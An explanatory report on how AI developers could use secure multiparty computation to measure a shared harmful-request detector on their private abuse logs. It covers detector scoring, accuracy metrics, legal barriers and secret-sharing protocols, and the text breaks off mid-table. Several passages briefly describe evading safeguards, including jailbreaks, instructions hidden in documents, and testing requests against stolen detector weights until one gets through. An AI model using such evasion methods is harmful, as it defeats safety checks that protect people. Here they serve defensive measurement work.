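# Secure multiparty computation for measuring a shared harmful-request detector on AI developers' private abuse logs

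## What is a shared harmful-request detector, and what would a joint measurement report?

A harmful-request detector is a classifier, usually a language model, that marks a request to an AI model as harmful or not. Companies that offer AI models to the public run detectors because some users ask for help with weapons, malware, fraud and other abuse. A detector is shared when several developers use the same one.

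Researchers usually test detectors on public benchmarks, which are collections of labeled requests. Accuracy varies widely between benchmarks, and the Microsoft paper *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) warns that benchmark results may be a poor guide to performance on real traffic. Each developer has better evidence in its abuse log, a private record of requests, accounts and decisions connected with suspected misuse. A joint measurement would report one set of accuracy figures for the detector, computed over several developers' logs together.

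Joint measurement is difficult because no developer will show its log to the others. Cryptographers have built methods for computing on data while keeping it secret, and organisations in other fields have used some of them on sensitive records. Whether these methods could work for AI developers depends on the resources they require, what the resulting figure would reveal, and whether it would be accurate.

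### From request to decision

Granite Guardian, a family of detectors from IBM, shows the usual steps. As Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, describe it, software first places the request in a template, together with a written definition of the risk and an instruction to answer "Yes" or "No" to the question whether the message is harmful. The language model then assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Among the 20 likeliest tokens, the software adds up the probabilities of all variants of "Yes" and, separately, of all variants of "No". The score is the "Yes" share of the two:

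score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the variants of "Yes" have a total probability of 0.60 and the variants of "No" have 0.20, the score is 0.75. Finally, the detector compares the score with a threshold. It flags this request at a threshold of 0.5, which Padhi and colleagues used in their main tests, but lets it through at 0.8. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also stops more harmless ones. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that this trade-off is unavoidable.

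IBM has since released newer versions. It says the latest, Granite Guardian 4.1, works with any language model and checks both the model's inputs and outputs.

Other detectors work differently. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a pair of models that take a written policy and the content to judge, and return a conclusion with the reasoning behind it. A developer can change the policy without retraining the model. These models are slower than small classifiers, so for its own services OpenAI often runs small, fast classifiers first and passes only the content they flag to a reasoning model. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a detector from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba that has three labels: "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". The middle label is for content that some applications may treat as safe and others as unsafe. Controversial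 content counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

All three detectors are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their numerical parameters (the weights) and run them. But two developers with the same weights may still have different detectors, because one may write a stricter policy, set a lower threshold, or choose loose mode instead of strict. A joint measurement makes sense only if the participants agree on all of this beforehand.

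### The measures of accuracy

To measure a detector, someone has to know the right answer for each request. Setting the right answers against the detector's decisions gives four counts, which together make up the confusion matrix:

- true positives (TP): harmful requests that the detector flagged
- false negatives (FN): harmful requests that it missed
- false positives (FP): harmless requests that it flagged
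- true negatives (TN): harmless requests that it let through

Three common measures are ratios of these counts. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful.

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

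Faulkner and colleagues ran three open-weight detectors on 13 public datasets and averaged the results. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model missed 49% of harmful inputs and flagged 6% of harmless ones. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard missed 46% and flagged 7%, and a small, earlier-generation Granite Guardian missed 59% and flagged 10%. The datasets include jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards) and instructions hidden in documents, so miss rates for plainly worded harmful requests could be quite different.

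The table applies the gpt-oss-safeguard rates to 100,000 requests. The share of harmful requests in each column is an assumption chosen for illustration.

| | Half are harmful | 1 in 100 is harmful | 1 in 1,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged (TP) | 25,500 | 510 | 51 |
| Harmful, missed (FN) | 24,500 | 490 | 49 |
| Harmless, flagged (FP) | 3,000 | 5,940 | 5,994 |
| Harmless, let through (TN) | 47,000 | 93,060 | 93,906 |
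| Recall | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| False-positive rate | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Precision | 89.5% | 7.9% | 0.8% |

The detector is equally good in all three columns. Recall looks only at harmful requests and the false-positive rate only at harmless ones, so neither depends on the mix. Precision does. If π is the share of requests that are harmful, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

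As π shrinks, harmless requests so outnumber harmful ones that even a low false-positive rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. In the last column there are about 118 false alarms for each harmful request flagged. For half of the flags to be right at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 6% to about 0.05%. This is why Padhi and colleagues also report recall at fixed false-positive rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. At a false-positive rate of about 10%, their larger model caught 68% of harmful content.

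The problem is hard to see on benchmarks because they contain so much harmful material. In the set that Padhi and colleagues assembled, 233 of the 359 prompts from one benchmark are harmful, and so are all 239 from another. Even ToxicChat, which consists of real users' messages to a public chatbot demonstration, is 13% harmful by their count. Their larger model's precision of 78% on the pooled benchmarks would not carry over to a service where one request in a thousand is harmful. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can instead undervalue a detector. In the table's last column, the detector is right 94% of the time, but one that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

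Many papers summarise precision (P) and recall (R) in a single number, F1, which equals 2PR / (P + R). Like precision, F1 depends on the mix, and it can also change a lot with the choice of mode. The larger Qwen3Guard, with the same weights throughout, scores 68.9 out of 100 on ToxicChat in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, another benchmark, strict mode scores higher, at 91.4 compared with 76.0 in loose mode.

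The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every harmful request above every harmless one has an AUC of 1. The larger Granite Guardian reached 0.871, so it scored the harmful request higher in about 87 of every 100 such pairs. The AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but it does not depend on any threshold, so it cannot show how many false alarms a particular threshold will produce.

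A natural way to start a joint measurement is to add up the developers' confusion matrices, count by count, and compute the ratios from the totals. Suppose one developer's log holds 1,000 harmful requests, of which the detector flagged 900, and another's holds 100, of which it flagged 20. The larger log dominates the totals, so joint recall is 920 / 1,100, or 84%, even though the detector missed four out of five harmful requests at the second developer. A joint AUC requires more than the four counts, because it compares the scores of one developer's harmful requests with those of another's harmless ones. Nobody can compute it from logs that record only decisions, and Faulkner and colleagues note that commercial detectors often return nothing else.

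### What an abuse log holds

Developers publish little about their logs beyond what their privacy terms require, though those terms are fairly specific. According to OpenAI's documentation for business customers, its abuse monitoring logs may contain prompts, the model's responses and data derived from them, such as classifier outputs. By default the company keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. It also holds account information and profiles of end users, which can link a request to its sender.

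Some entries also carry a human label. Google's *Abuse monitoring* page, which covers its Gemini models, says that authorised employees may review flagged content and confirm or correct the automatic classification. Their decisions provide the true labels that a confusion matrix needs. But reviewers who see only flagged content can only separate true positives from false positives, which is enough to calculate precision. Recall also requires the number of harmful requests that the detector missed, and nobody has reviewed those.

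Developers keep their logs for different lengths of time. Google keeps prompts, context and outputs for 55 days. Anthropic keeps the text of chats that its systems flag for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, so a score can remain for years after the text needed to check it has been deleted. Google Cloud also sells access to other companies' models, and for those it designates as "Advanced AI", it logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days.

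Part of the traffic never enters a readable log. Under Zero Data Retention, approved OpenAI customers can have their content left out. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that looks for misuse across a customer's related requests while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure or under customer-controlled encryption keys. When the system raises an alert, OpenAI's staff learn the alert's category and severity but see the text only if the customer shares it. OpenAI can therefore count these customers' alerts but cannot establish on its own how many were correct.

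### What needs protecting

The log is the most obviously sensitive item. OpenAI says its customers handle financial records, health data, confidential business plans and proprietary research, and any of these can appear in a prompt. A developer that has promised to keep such content from its own staff can hardly share it with a competitor.

The detector's weights may also need protection. Those of gpt-oss-safeguard, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian do not, because they are already public. Other detectors have closed weights, including Constitutional Classifiers, which guard a frontier model (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026, *HaloGuard 2.0*). The owner of a closed detector has a commercial reason to keep the weights private. The owner also has a security reason, because anyone who has the weights can test harmful requests in private until one gets through.

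If the weights are open, each developer can run the detector over its own log on its own machines, and the parties need secure computation only to combine a few counts. If the weights' owner may not see the log and the log's holder may not see the weights, they need secure inference, which means running the whole model under secure computation on every request they want to score.

Each developer also has reasons to hide its own score. A recall of 20% would interest its customers, regulators and rivals, and abusers could use it to see where they are least likely to be caught. The underlying counts reveal how much misuse the developer sees and, if the log covers all traffic, how much business it does. A developer might agree to publish a joint figure but refuse to publish its own.

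Proposals for computing on this kind of data often use four techniques. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a family of protocols that let parties compute a function of their private inputs while learning only the output and what it implies. Private set intersection (PSI) finds the items that two or more private lists have in common, or a statistic about the overlap, without revealing the rest. A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that runs verified code on data the machine's operator cannot read. With all three, the agreed result can still reveal information about the inputs. Differential privacy limits this by adding calibrated noise to the result, so that any one record only slightly changes the probability of any given result.

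## What do AI developers share about misuse today, and what keeps them from pooling their logs?

AI developers exchange information about jailbreaks, dangerous capabilities and the people who misuse their models. This is useful because a user whom one developer bans can move to another's model or use several at once, as de Mello Barreto points out in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (2025). The exchanges that developers have described publicly involve findings and tools, not whole logs.

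### What developers share

The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose member firms signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anything they share must fall into one of three categories:

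- vulnerabilities: flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
- threats: attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and the technical traces they leave
- capabilities of concern: abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Recipients may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security. These include evaluating models, strengthening safeguards and improving systems that detect potential misuse.

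Measuring a shared detector would suit those purposes, though it is less clear whether its accuracy figures fall into one of the three categories. Low recall on requests about biological weapons is plausibly a weakness in a safeguard. But the Forum deliberately limited the agreement to the most serious risks distinctive to frontier AI, and abuse logs also record more common misuse such as fraud.

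The Forum says that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms. Outsiders can't easily check this, because there are very few public details of how the exchange works. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports this lack of detail. The Forum now plans to admit other frontier developers, explore sharing with governments, and develop, host and distribute more safety tools, which could include a shared detector.

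Companies also publish accounts of misuse they have stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, an espionage campaign that Anthropic links to Russia, the operators used AI to rebuild their malware whenever security software detected it. Anthropic says it shared intelligence on such cases with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Reports like this help other developers recognise the same people and methods, but they cannot show how well a detector works. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, while measuring recall requires counting all harmful requests, including routine and undetected ones.

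Sometimes a developer gives away a detector. In November 2026, OpenAI released a tool for finding child sexual abuse material, along with guidance for other developers (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*). Each company that adopts such a tool can run it on its own data, but the companies would still have to combine their results to learn how well it works across the industry.

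OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to a joint measurement in 2025, when each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's public models. Felstead says this showed that competitors can work together on safety. Neither company had to share its abuse log, because each used its own tests and the models were already public.

The developers have been more hesitant about distillation, training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed large-scale attempts by Chinese companies to copy their models in this way. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the think tank CNAS has suggested that US developers combat distillation by sharing account indicators, network origins, behaviour patterns and prompt fingerprints. But Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that because of antitrust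 law, members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

A new standards body may take on some of this work. On 15 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that the biggest AI companies were working to create one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. They have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and are modelling it on FINRA, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body would write rules on how developers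 test models before launch, how they report safety incidents, and how outside auditors are certified.

None of these functions involves abuse logs, though an organisation that certifies auditors might be well placed to host a joint measurement. The planners have not settled whether it would carry out tests itself. Li (2026) reports in a Chinese-language article for Wallstreetcn that they do not expect to cover Meta or most developers of open models at first. Some people in the industry fear that the new standards could keep such competitors out.

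### Logs that developers do not hold

A joint measurement would need some evidence that no developer's log contains, such as the requests of OpenAI customers with Zero Data Retention. Automated checks still run on those requests, but until recently they ran on each interaction separately, which made it hard to catch someone who probes the safeguards repeatedly, spreads an attack over several accounts or disguises it as routine research.

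OpenAI and Anthropic initially handled this problem differently. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that in August 2026, Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, the system that searches for patterns across a customer's requests without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI was testing it with early customers and planned to begin a wider rollout in September.

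Anthropic has since moved towards the same arrangement. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that came with data retention. After consulting more than 100 customers, the company designed a system that lets them keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated software analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends its flags straight to the customer, without requiring an Anthropic employee to review them. The rollout was due to begin in autumn 2026, and each part is optional.

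Anthropic says a human reviewer still adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives, but under the new system that reviewer can be the customer's own employee. Hundreds of banks, law firms and manufacturers would then hold the true labels for this traffic, and a developer could not include those labels in a joint confusion matrix unless its customers shared them.

Developers still retain plenty of traffic. Private Safety Processing does not extend to consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero retention, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Businesses can still use Anthropic's Fable models under its standard retention terms. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps images flagged as such for manual review even when it keeps nothing else. Developers could therefore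 measure a detector on consumer chats and on the traffic of businesses that accept retention. The result might not hold for customers that have opted out of retention, whose requests may be quite different.

### Trade secrets

An abuse log is commercially valuable even without customer names because it shows what people use a model for and which safeguards work. Some logs also contain the model's responses, which companies doing distillation try to collect to train their own models. A developer that handed over its log would therefore give a competitor possible training data as well as evidence about a detector.

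A contract can forbid this, as the Forum's list of permitted uses does, and the Forum says it has built legal and technical protections for members' intellectual property. But a recipient cannot unlearn what it has read, and a breach may be hard to prove. Sharing also carries a legal risk, because US law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The Forum also notes that companies share less when they fear a regulatory penalty, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It warns against designing exchanges that accidentally trigger a duty to report incidents. The same fears could affect a joint measurement. If a developer learned that its detector missed most requests about biological weapons, it would have a written record of that weakness, which a regulator or plaintiff might later ask to see. Keeping the figure from competitors would not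 remove this risk, because the developer could usually work out its own score from its own log.

### Antitrust law

US antitrust law restricts some agreements between competitors to protect competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". As Felstead explains, courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits for competition against the harm. They treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as illegal per se, meaning regardless of their actual effects.

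Exchanging information can also cause trouble, because competitors who know each other's future prices, product plans or customer data can coordinate without a formal agreement. An abuse log could contain customer data and request volumes. A detector's recall is much less closely related to prices and sales.

Felstead doubts that genuine safety collaboration would usually break antitrust law. Most of it, including shared incident reports and joint testing, would probably survive the rule of reason. But companies cannot be sure beforehand. The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all enforce the law, and private plaintiffs can ordinarily claim three times their actual losses. A cautious company lawyer may decide that a safety project is not worth the risk.

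The companies also have less official guidance since December 2024, when the two federal agencies withdrew their 2000 *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*. The guidelines included "safety zones" in which the agencies presumed a collaboration lawful. One applied to participants with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another to research that at least three independent efforts could replace. Felstead thinks neither would have helped the leading AI developers much, since there are so few of them. Still, the guidelines explained how the agencies would reason about a new case.

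*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that fear of antitrust law is now a central factor keeping AI developers from working together on security. Its evidence consists largely of company statements, off-the-record remarks by employees and Meserole's testimony. The people behind these statements all work for organisations that would benefit from an antitrust exemption. The writers disclose that they have a stake too, since they developed a legislative proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which later advised the sponsors of the bill they recommend. They acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. It is hard to tell how much more the companies would share if the legal risk disappeared.

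Just Security's writers rely on a precedent from cybersecurity. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the FTC found that some companies were reluctant to share information about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies announced that the law should not prevent legitimate sharing. Their statement did not bind private plaintiffs or the states, and in 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts certain exchanges of threat information from antitrust law. The writers concede that the exemption may not have changed much about what was legal, and they think its main benefit was certainty.

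A bill introduced on 23 July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would do something similar for AI. It has sponsors from both parties in both houses of Congress. It would protect companies that share information or help each other to address any of six kinds of risk:

- theft or weaponisation of AI, including by distillation, by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, if it seriously threatens national security
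- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- certain serious risks to critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of the ability to oversee or switch off AI
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the other risks
- weaknesses that allow unauthorised access, if the access creates one of the other risks or one of the four countries directs it

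A company relying on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address these risks. It would need internal controls to prevent other uses of the information. The Department of Justice could also ask a court to stop conduct likely to make the risks worse.

One reason for caution is that the bill would protect agreements to delay developing or releasing a model, provided the companies first notified the Department of Justice. Such agreements restrict output, which courts ordinarily treat as illegal per se because it so often harms customers. Felstead, who supports an exemption for information sharing, also notes that a few companies already dominate parts of the AI industry. An exemption could help the largest developers more than their smaller rivals, although the bill would protect both.

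The argument for the bill is largely that researchers who discover an urgent threat cannot wait months for the FTC to give an advisory opinion or for the Department of Justice to review a proposal. A joint measurement is an easier case because developers would plan it well in advance and could wait.

The developers would also sign a contract, which may bring them under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. The Act requires courts to judge a joint research venture under the rule of reason, and participants that notify the antitrust agencies can limit any damages to actual losses. Felstead thinks it would probably cover developers who exchange technical benchmarks or design safety tests together. The Act does not protect exchanges of information about costs, sales or prices unless the venture reasonably requires them. Participants might therefore have to justify revealing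 their request volumes, and a method that hides each company's counts would make that justification easier.

The new bill, by contrast, might cover only part of a joint measurement, because it includes requests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks but not ordinary fraud. Neither law would protect every related agreement. If developers also agreed to use the test's threshold in their products, they would be jointly deciding what to sell, which is harder to defend as research.

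### Privacy law and the status of data under MPC

Abuse logs contain private messages, some from people who have done nothing wrong. In the United States, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts what a provider may do with its users' communications. De Mello Barreto lists several exceptions, including consent, the ordinary course of business and the protection of the provider's rights and property. A provider may also disclose messages to law enforcement when it receives a valid legal order or reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

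These exceptions give developers considerable freedom to monitor their own services, but a developer would have to find one that covers giving readable messages to a competitor, most likely consent. Companies usually claim to have obtained consent through their privacy policies, but de Mello Barreto notes that lawyers often question whether this is enough.

European and British data protection law covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. An organisation needs a legal basis for every use of such data and must tell the people it describes who will receive it. These rules don't apply to truly anonymous data, so the legal status of MPC depends largely on what the other parties receive. In many MPC protocols, each participant splits its data into random-looking pieces called shares and sends them to different parties. A single share reveals nothing about the data,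 but anyone who holds enough shares can reconstruct it.

In its 2023 guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies, the UK Information Commissioner's Office presents MPC as a way to share no more information than necessary and to reduce the damage from a security breach. Data-protection law requires both, so the guidance gives developers a reason to prefer MPC to a shared database. But the Office also warns that not every privacy-enhancing technology makes data anonymous, so a company that uses one cannot assume that the law no longer applies.

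The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued recommendations in 2021 on sending personal data abroad. It accepted that splitting data between processors in different countries, which may then compute on it with MPC, can be an effective safeguard if two conditions are met. No single piece may identify anyone, even in combination with what the local authorities already know, and the protocol must withstand participants that actively break its rules. The Board presented this as a way to protect a transfer of personal data and did not conclude that the data stops being personal.

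A 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB*, offers some support for a more generous view. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had replaced people's names with codes before sending their comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that such data may not be personal for a recipient that has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. The comments remained personal data for the agency, which could match the codes to names, and it had to tell people in advance who would receive them.

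By this reasoning, data used in MPC could be personal data for one party and not for another. The developer that owns a log can still read the original records, so they remain personal data for that developer. It needs a legal basis for using them in the computation and may have to tell its users. A competitor that holds one share and has no realistic way to get the others has a good argument that it holds no personal data. That argument would be weaker if the parties could easily combine their shares, for example because one cloud company ran all their servers. None of the three texts deals with AI developers' abuse logs, and the judgment concerned coded comments that anyone could read, whereas a secret share is meaningless on its own.

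The legal question is much smaller if the detector's weights are open, because only shares of a few totals leave each developer's machines. Totals over thousands of requests do not normally identify anyone, although very small counts can. With a closed detector, the text of every request would have to enter the computation in protected form, and the developers would need to know the legal status of that protected text before they began.

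## How does secure multiparty computation produce a joint score?

In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao, in *Protocols for Secure Computations*, asked how two millionaires could find out who is richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth. He treated this as one case of a general problem, in which several people each hold a private number and want to compute a function of them all. Joint recall is another case, where the private numbers are the developers' counts and the function is a ratio of their totals.

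Suppose Alice has i million and Bob has j million, both whole numbers from 1 to 10. Anyone can encrypt a number with Alice's public key, but only Alice can decrypt it. Yao's solution then works as follows:

1. Bob picks a large random number x and encrypts it with Alice's key, which gives k. He sends Alice the number k − j + 1.
2. Alice decrypts ten consecutive numbers, starting with the one Bob sent. The j-th of them is k, so the j-th result is x. The other nine results are meaningless, and Alice cannot tell which one is x.
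3. Alice divides each result by a random prime and keeps the remainders. She leaves the first i remainders alone, adds 1 to each of the others, and sends Bob the prime and the list.
4. Bob checks the j-th number on the list. If it equals the remainder of x, Alice has at least as much money as he does. If Alice has added 1 to it, Bob is richer. He tells Alice the answer.

If Alice has 7 million and Bob has 4 million, Bob finds the fourth number unchanged and concludes that Alice is at least as rich as he is. He cannot tell which other numbers she changed, because he does not know what they were before.

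Yao noted that this method becomes impractical when the range is large, because the list needs an entry for every possible amount. Most modern protocols use secret sharing or garbled circuits instead.

### The definition of security

Cryptographers define a protocol's security by comparison with an ideal world. *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009) describes an ideal world in which a perfectly trustworthy outsider collects everyone's inputs, computes the function and gives each party its result. In reality, the parties have no such outsider and can only send each other messages. The protocol they follow is secure if nobody can do more harm by attacking it than they could in the ideal world.

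For parties that follow the rules, there is a more direct way to put this. Whatever a party sees during the protocol, it could have produced by itself from its own input and output:

view ≈ S(input, output)

The view consists of the party's input, its random choices and all the messages it receives. S is a simulator, an efficient program that takes only the party's input and output and produces a simulated view. The symbol ≈ means that no efficient program can distinguish the simulated view from a real one, except with negligible probability. If the party could have generated the messages itself, it learns nothing from them beyond its input and output.

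The definition does not limit what the output reveals. If two firms add up their counts, each can subtract its own from the total and learn the other's. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation*, a 2026 paper that trains and runs a medical model under MPC, therefore treats leakage from the released result as outside MPC's protection.

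### Secret sharing

The textbook example of MPC is a secure sum. Suppose the detector missed 40 harmful requests at firm A, 25 at firm B and 35 at firm C. The firms want the total, but none will reveal its own number. They agree to calculate modulo 1,000, which means keeping only the last three digits of any sum.

Firm A picks two random numbers from 0 to 999, say 512 and 333. It then picks a third, 195, so that the three add up to 1,040, which is 40 modulo 1,000. These three numbers are its shares. It keeps 512 and sends 333 to B and 195 to C. The other firms split their numbers in the same way.

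| | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C | Missed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 512 | 333 | 195 | 40 |
| Firm B | 700 | 210 | 115 | 25 |
| Firm C | 90 | 480 | 465 | 35 |
| Total, modulo 1,000 | 302 | 23 | 775 | 100 |

Each firm adds up the shares it holds and announces the total. The three totals, 302, 23 and 775, add up to 1,100, which is 100 modulo 1,000. The detector therefore missed 100 harmful requests across the three logs. If the logs contain 1,000 harmful requests in total, joint recall is (1,000 − 100) / 1,000, or 90%.

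The firms could also use a secure sum to count harmful requests, but they would need a larger modulus because a total of 1,000 is the same as 0 modulo 1,000.

Someone who holds two of A's shares, 512 and 333, learns nothing about A's count. The shares add up to 845, so a third share of 195 would make the count 40, 180 would make it 25, and 155 would make it 0. Every value from 0 to 999 is equally likely.

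The simulation test confirms that the announced totals are harmless too. Firm A sees its own shares, the 700 and 90 that it receives, and the other firms' totals of 23 and 775. A simulator that knows only A's count and the final result can forge all of this:

- It splits 40 at random and invents two random incoming shares.
- It adds up A's column, picks a random total for B, and chooses C's total so that all three add up to 100.

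In a real run these numbers are just as random and satisfy the same condition, so the forged numbers can't be told apart from real ones. If B and C worked together, they could work out A's count simply by subtracting 25 and 35 from the result, which the definition allows.

This kind of sharing requires every share to recover the secret, so the firms cannot finish if one of them loses its shares. Shamir's scheme, published in 1979, avoids this problem. Heilmann, Althaus and colleagues (2025), in *N-Parties Private Structure and Parameter Learning for Sum-Product Networks*, use it to train a statistical model on several parties' data. To let any t of n parties recover a secret c₀, its owner picks the other coefficients of a polynomial at random:

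f(x) = c₀ + c₁x + … + cₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹ (mod p)

Here p is a prime number, and the parties receive f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on. With t = 2, the polynomial is a straight line. If the secret is 40, p is 1,009 and the random coefficient is 500, the first three shares are 540, 31 and 531. Any two of them determine the line and its value at x = 0, which is the secret. One share alone is consistent with every possible secret, because a line can join it to any value at x = 0.

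Adding two secrets is easy under either scheme, because each party adds the shares it holds. Multiplying them is harder, because when parties multiply their Shamir shares, they get points on a polynomial of twice the degree. For example, the product of two lines is a parabola, which takes three points to determine rather than two. After a few more multiplications, there would not be enough parties to recover the result.

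The parties therefore bring the degree back down after each multiplication. In one method, they share a random number r, which nobody knows, once on a parabola and once on a line. If the product is 600 and r is 250, they use the parabola shares to reveal the difference, 350, which doesn't reveal the product because r is random. Each party then adds 350 to its line share of r. The parties now hold shares of 600 on a line.

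The parties can compute any function that a computer can by writing it as a circuit of additions and multiplications, called gates. For bits, multiplication is AND and addition modulo 2 is exclusive or. Lindell and Pinkas note that the number of message rounds in this kind of protocol grows with the circuit's depth, the longest chain of gates that depend on one another. A secure sum needs no multiplications, so it is one of the easiest functions to compute under MPC.

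### Garbled circuits

Yao's other well-known method, the garbled circuit, is for two parties and needs only a small, fixed number of rounds of communication, however deep the circuit is. Alice encrypts the whole circuit, and Bob evaluates it without knowing what the encrypted values represent.

Suppose Alice and Bob each supply one input bit to an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both bits are 1. Alice creates six random keys: A0 and A1 for the two possible values of her bit, B0 and B1 for Bob's, and C0 and C1 for the output. For each pair of one A key and one B key, she encrypts the matching output key under both.

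| Alice's bit | Bob's bit | Output | What Alice encrypts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | C0, under A0 and B0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | C0, under A0 and B1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | C0, under A1 and B0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | C1, under A1 and B1 |

Alice sends Bob the four encrypted entries in random order, together with the key for her own bit. If her bit is 1, she sends A1. The key looks random, so Bob cannot tell which bit it represents.

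Bob also needs the key for his own bit, but he does not want Alice to learn the bit. Alice cannot send him both B0 and B1, because he could then work out the output for both values. They solve this with oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver gets one of a sender's two messages without the sender learning which.

In the simplest version, Bob sends Alice two public keys but can decrypt messages for only one of them. Alice encrypts B0 under one key and B1 under the other. Bob can read only the value he needs, and Alice can't tell which one that is because the two keys look alike to her. Lindell and Pinkas say that real protocols are somewhat more complicated, partly because it is not always possible to create a public key without also knowing how to decrypt messages encrypted under it.

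If Bob's bit is 0, he now has A1 and B0. He tries to decrypt all four entries, but only one decrypts, and it gives him C0. In a larger circuit he would use C0 as an input key for the next gate, without knowing that it stands for 0. Alice tells him which key means 0 and which means 1 only for the final outputs.

Bob needs one oblivious transfer for each bit of his input, and Alice must send a table for every gate. This is manageable for adding or comparing a few numbers, but a language model would need an enormous circuit.

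Yao proved in 1982 that some functions require far more communication to compute privately than without privacy. Two people with n-bit inputs never need to send more than about n bits if privacy doesn't matter, but computing a randomly chosen function privately requires more than 2^(n/2) bits once n is large. Useful functions are rarely random, and for a function with a small circuit, the communication needed for private computation grows roughly in proportion to the circuit's size.

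### Parties that cheat or collude

So far, every party has followed the protocol. A semi-honest party also follows it but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, while a malicious party may deviate from it in any way.

The secure sum does not protect against malicious parties. Suppose C waits for A and B to announce 302 and 23. C can then add its own total, 775, and work out that the true result is 100. If it announces 675 instead, the three totals add up to 1,000, which is 0 modulo 1,000. The detector then appears to have missed nothing, and only C knows the true result.

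Stronger protocols add checks that expose this kind of cheating. In one version of the garbled circuit, for example, Alice sends many copies so that Bob can open some of them and check that she built them correctly. Her chance of cheating successfully falls exponentially with the number of copies. In 2009 Lindell and Pinkas considered general protocols against malicious parties too slow even for small circuits, but such protocols have since become much faster.

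The number of dishonest parties also matters, because they may work together. Lindell and Pinkas summarise what is possible in theory against malicious parties. The table applies their thresholds to six participants, the number of companies that signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement.

| Dishonest parties | Out of six | What a protocol can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than a third | 1 | Inputs stay private, and every honest party gets a correct result |
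| Fewer than half | Up to 2 | The same, if the parties have a broadcast channel, which ensures that everyone receives the same message |
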